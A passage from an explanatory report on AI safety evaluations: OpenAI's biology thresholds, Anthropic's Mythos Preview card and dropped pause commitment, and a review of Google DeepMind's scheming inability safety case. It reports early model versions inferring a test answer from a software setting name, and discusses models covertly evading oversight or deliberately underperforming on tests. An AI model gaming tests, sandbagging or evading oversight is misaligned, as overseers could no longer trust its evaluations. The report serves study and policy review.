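| Predict which animal cells some bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predict how a virus and its bacterial host will evolve | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

Readers can see that Astra was below every threshold and roughly how far below. But OpenAI says most of these thresholds are difficult to set. It based them partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to revise them. A score of 0.60 on the protein test has no established connection to the ability to design a dangerous virus.

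The thresholds for less advanced abilities have a different problem, because models have already passed them. For a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so it depends heavily on how a few people did. Astra scored 48.4%, and OpenAI is considering retiring the test.

The company also disclosed faults in tests it had already decided to retire. In one, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model inferred that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true". Astra scored zero on this test, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. A low score on such a test would be weak support for the inability argument.

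Anthropic was more candid in its system card for Mythos Preview than in its 2025 reports, but it provided fewer clear tests. It wrote that the model had saturated many of its most objective evaluations, so it relied more on trends and on its own staff's impressions, which it called "inherently subjective". Readers can't check those impressions as they could check a score. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of AI progress into one.

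Anthropic applied its biology safeguards to Mythos Preview without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold, so the release did not depend on that judgement. Developers cannot do this for abilities that have no adequate safeguard.

### An outside review of an inability argument

One of the most explicit published inability arguments is in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Phuong and colleagues. The argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

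According to the safety case, a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm inside the company. Stealth means getting around human oversight as well as the most skilled people could, and situational awareness means a basic understanding of its own circumstances. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks that stood in for each ability and concluded that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause such harm.

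This structure has an advantage because lacking either ability would be enough. Suppose each finding of inability had a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, both findings would be wrong 4% of the time. But a model that deliberately underperformed on both sets of tests would make both findings wrong, so the chance of both being wrong could be as high as 20%.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument using methods from other safety-critical industries. They disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Software failures have caused large losses without anyone hiding anything. In 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading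 firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error.

CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Both incidents show that one approved change can be enough to cause major harm, which weakens the assumption that a model would have to evade skilled oversight for a long time. But both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could get a harmful change approved.

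Barrett and colleagues also found gaps in what the safety case covered. It was unclear whether it included a person misusing a scheming model, or harm from ordinary mistakes. It applied to "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not define which tools and memory counted as part of the system. A model that fails a test with few tools might pass with the tools that Google's staff give it.

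The reviewers objected that the evidence came almost entirely from watching the model attempt tasks. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, and some of the stealth tests overlapped. The reviewers argued that behavioural tests alone could not justify such a high-stakes decision, and they also wanted evidence about the company's development process and oversight.

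Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise took little part. It had already identified several weaknesses in its argument, but still expected the argument to hold for the near future. The reviewers praised the company for publishing the case and its tests, and attributed many of the gaps to the state of the field.

The reviewers could not establish whether the company used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or wrote it only as research. If it was only research, some of the reviewers' standards were too demanding, but one of the most carefully argued public cases that a model lacks a dangerous capability may also have played no part in the decision to deploy it. The review took six people about four months of combined work, so a regulator could afford to commission one for an important model, but it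 would be harder to fit into the few weeks that outside testers usually get.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had released Opus 4. In the old version, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide them. The new version drops that commitment and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

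Anthropic gave unclear test results as one of its reasons. Its quick biology tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was either low or high, and slower studies had not settled the question. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty made its case weak.

The company also said that governments had moved slowly and now prioritized competitiveness and growth. It doubted that it could meet its higher safety levels alone, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

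The old commitment was weaker than many people had believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent protections. They also say Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to pause. Ambiguous tests make that incentive more dangerous, because a company can more easily choose the convenient interpretation.

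Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. Their view still became more positive over time, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise a company would not keep. Anthropic also kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to try to match any competitor's safeguards that were more effective and similar in cost.

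Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a list of non-binding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. In the reports, the company has to explain why it decided to go ahead, which is much of what Stein-Perlman had asked for. It could also conclude that the risk is too high and still defend a release, for example because competitors are just as dangerous. An outside expert has to review a report only under certain conditions. In February, Anthropic said none of its current models met them, although it was already running trial reviews.
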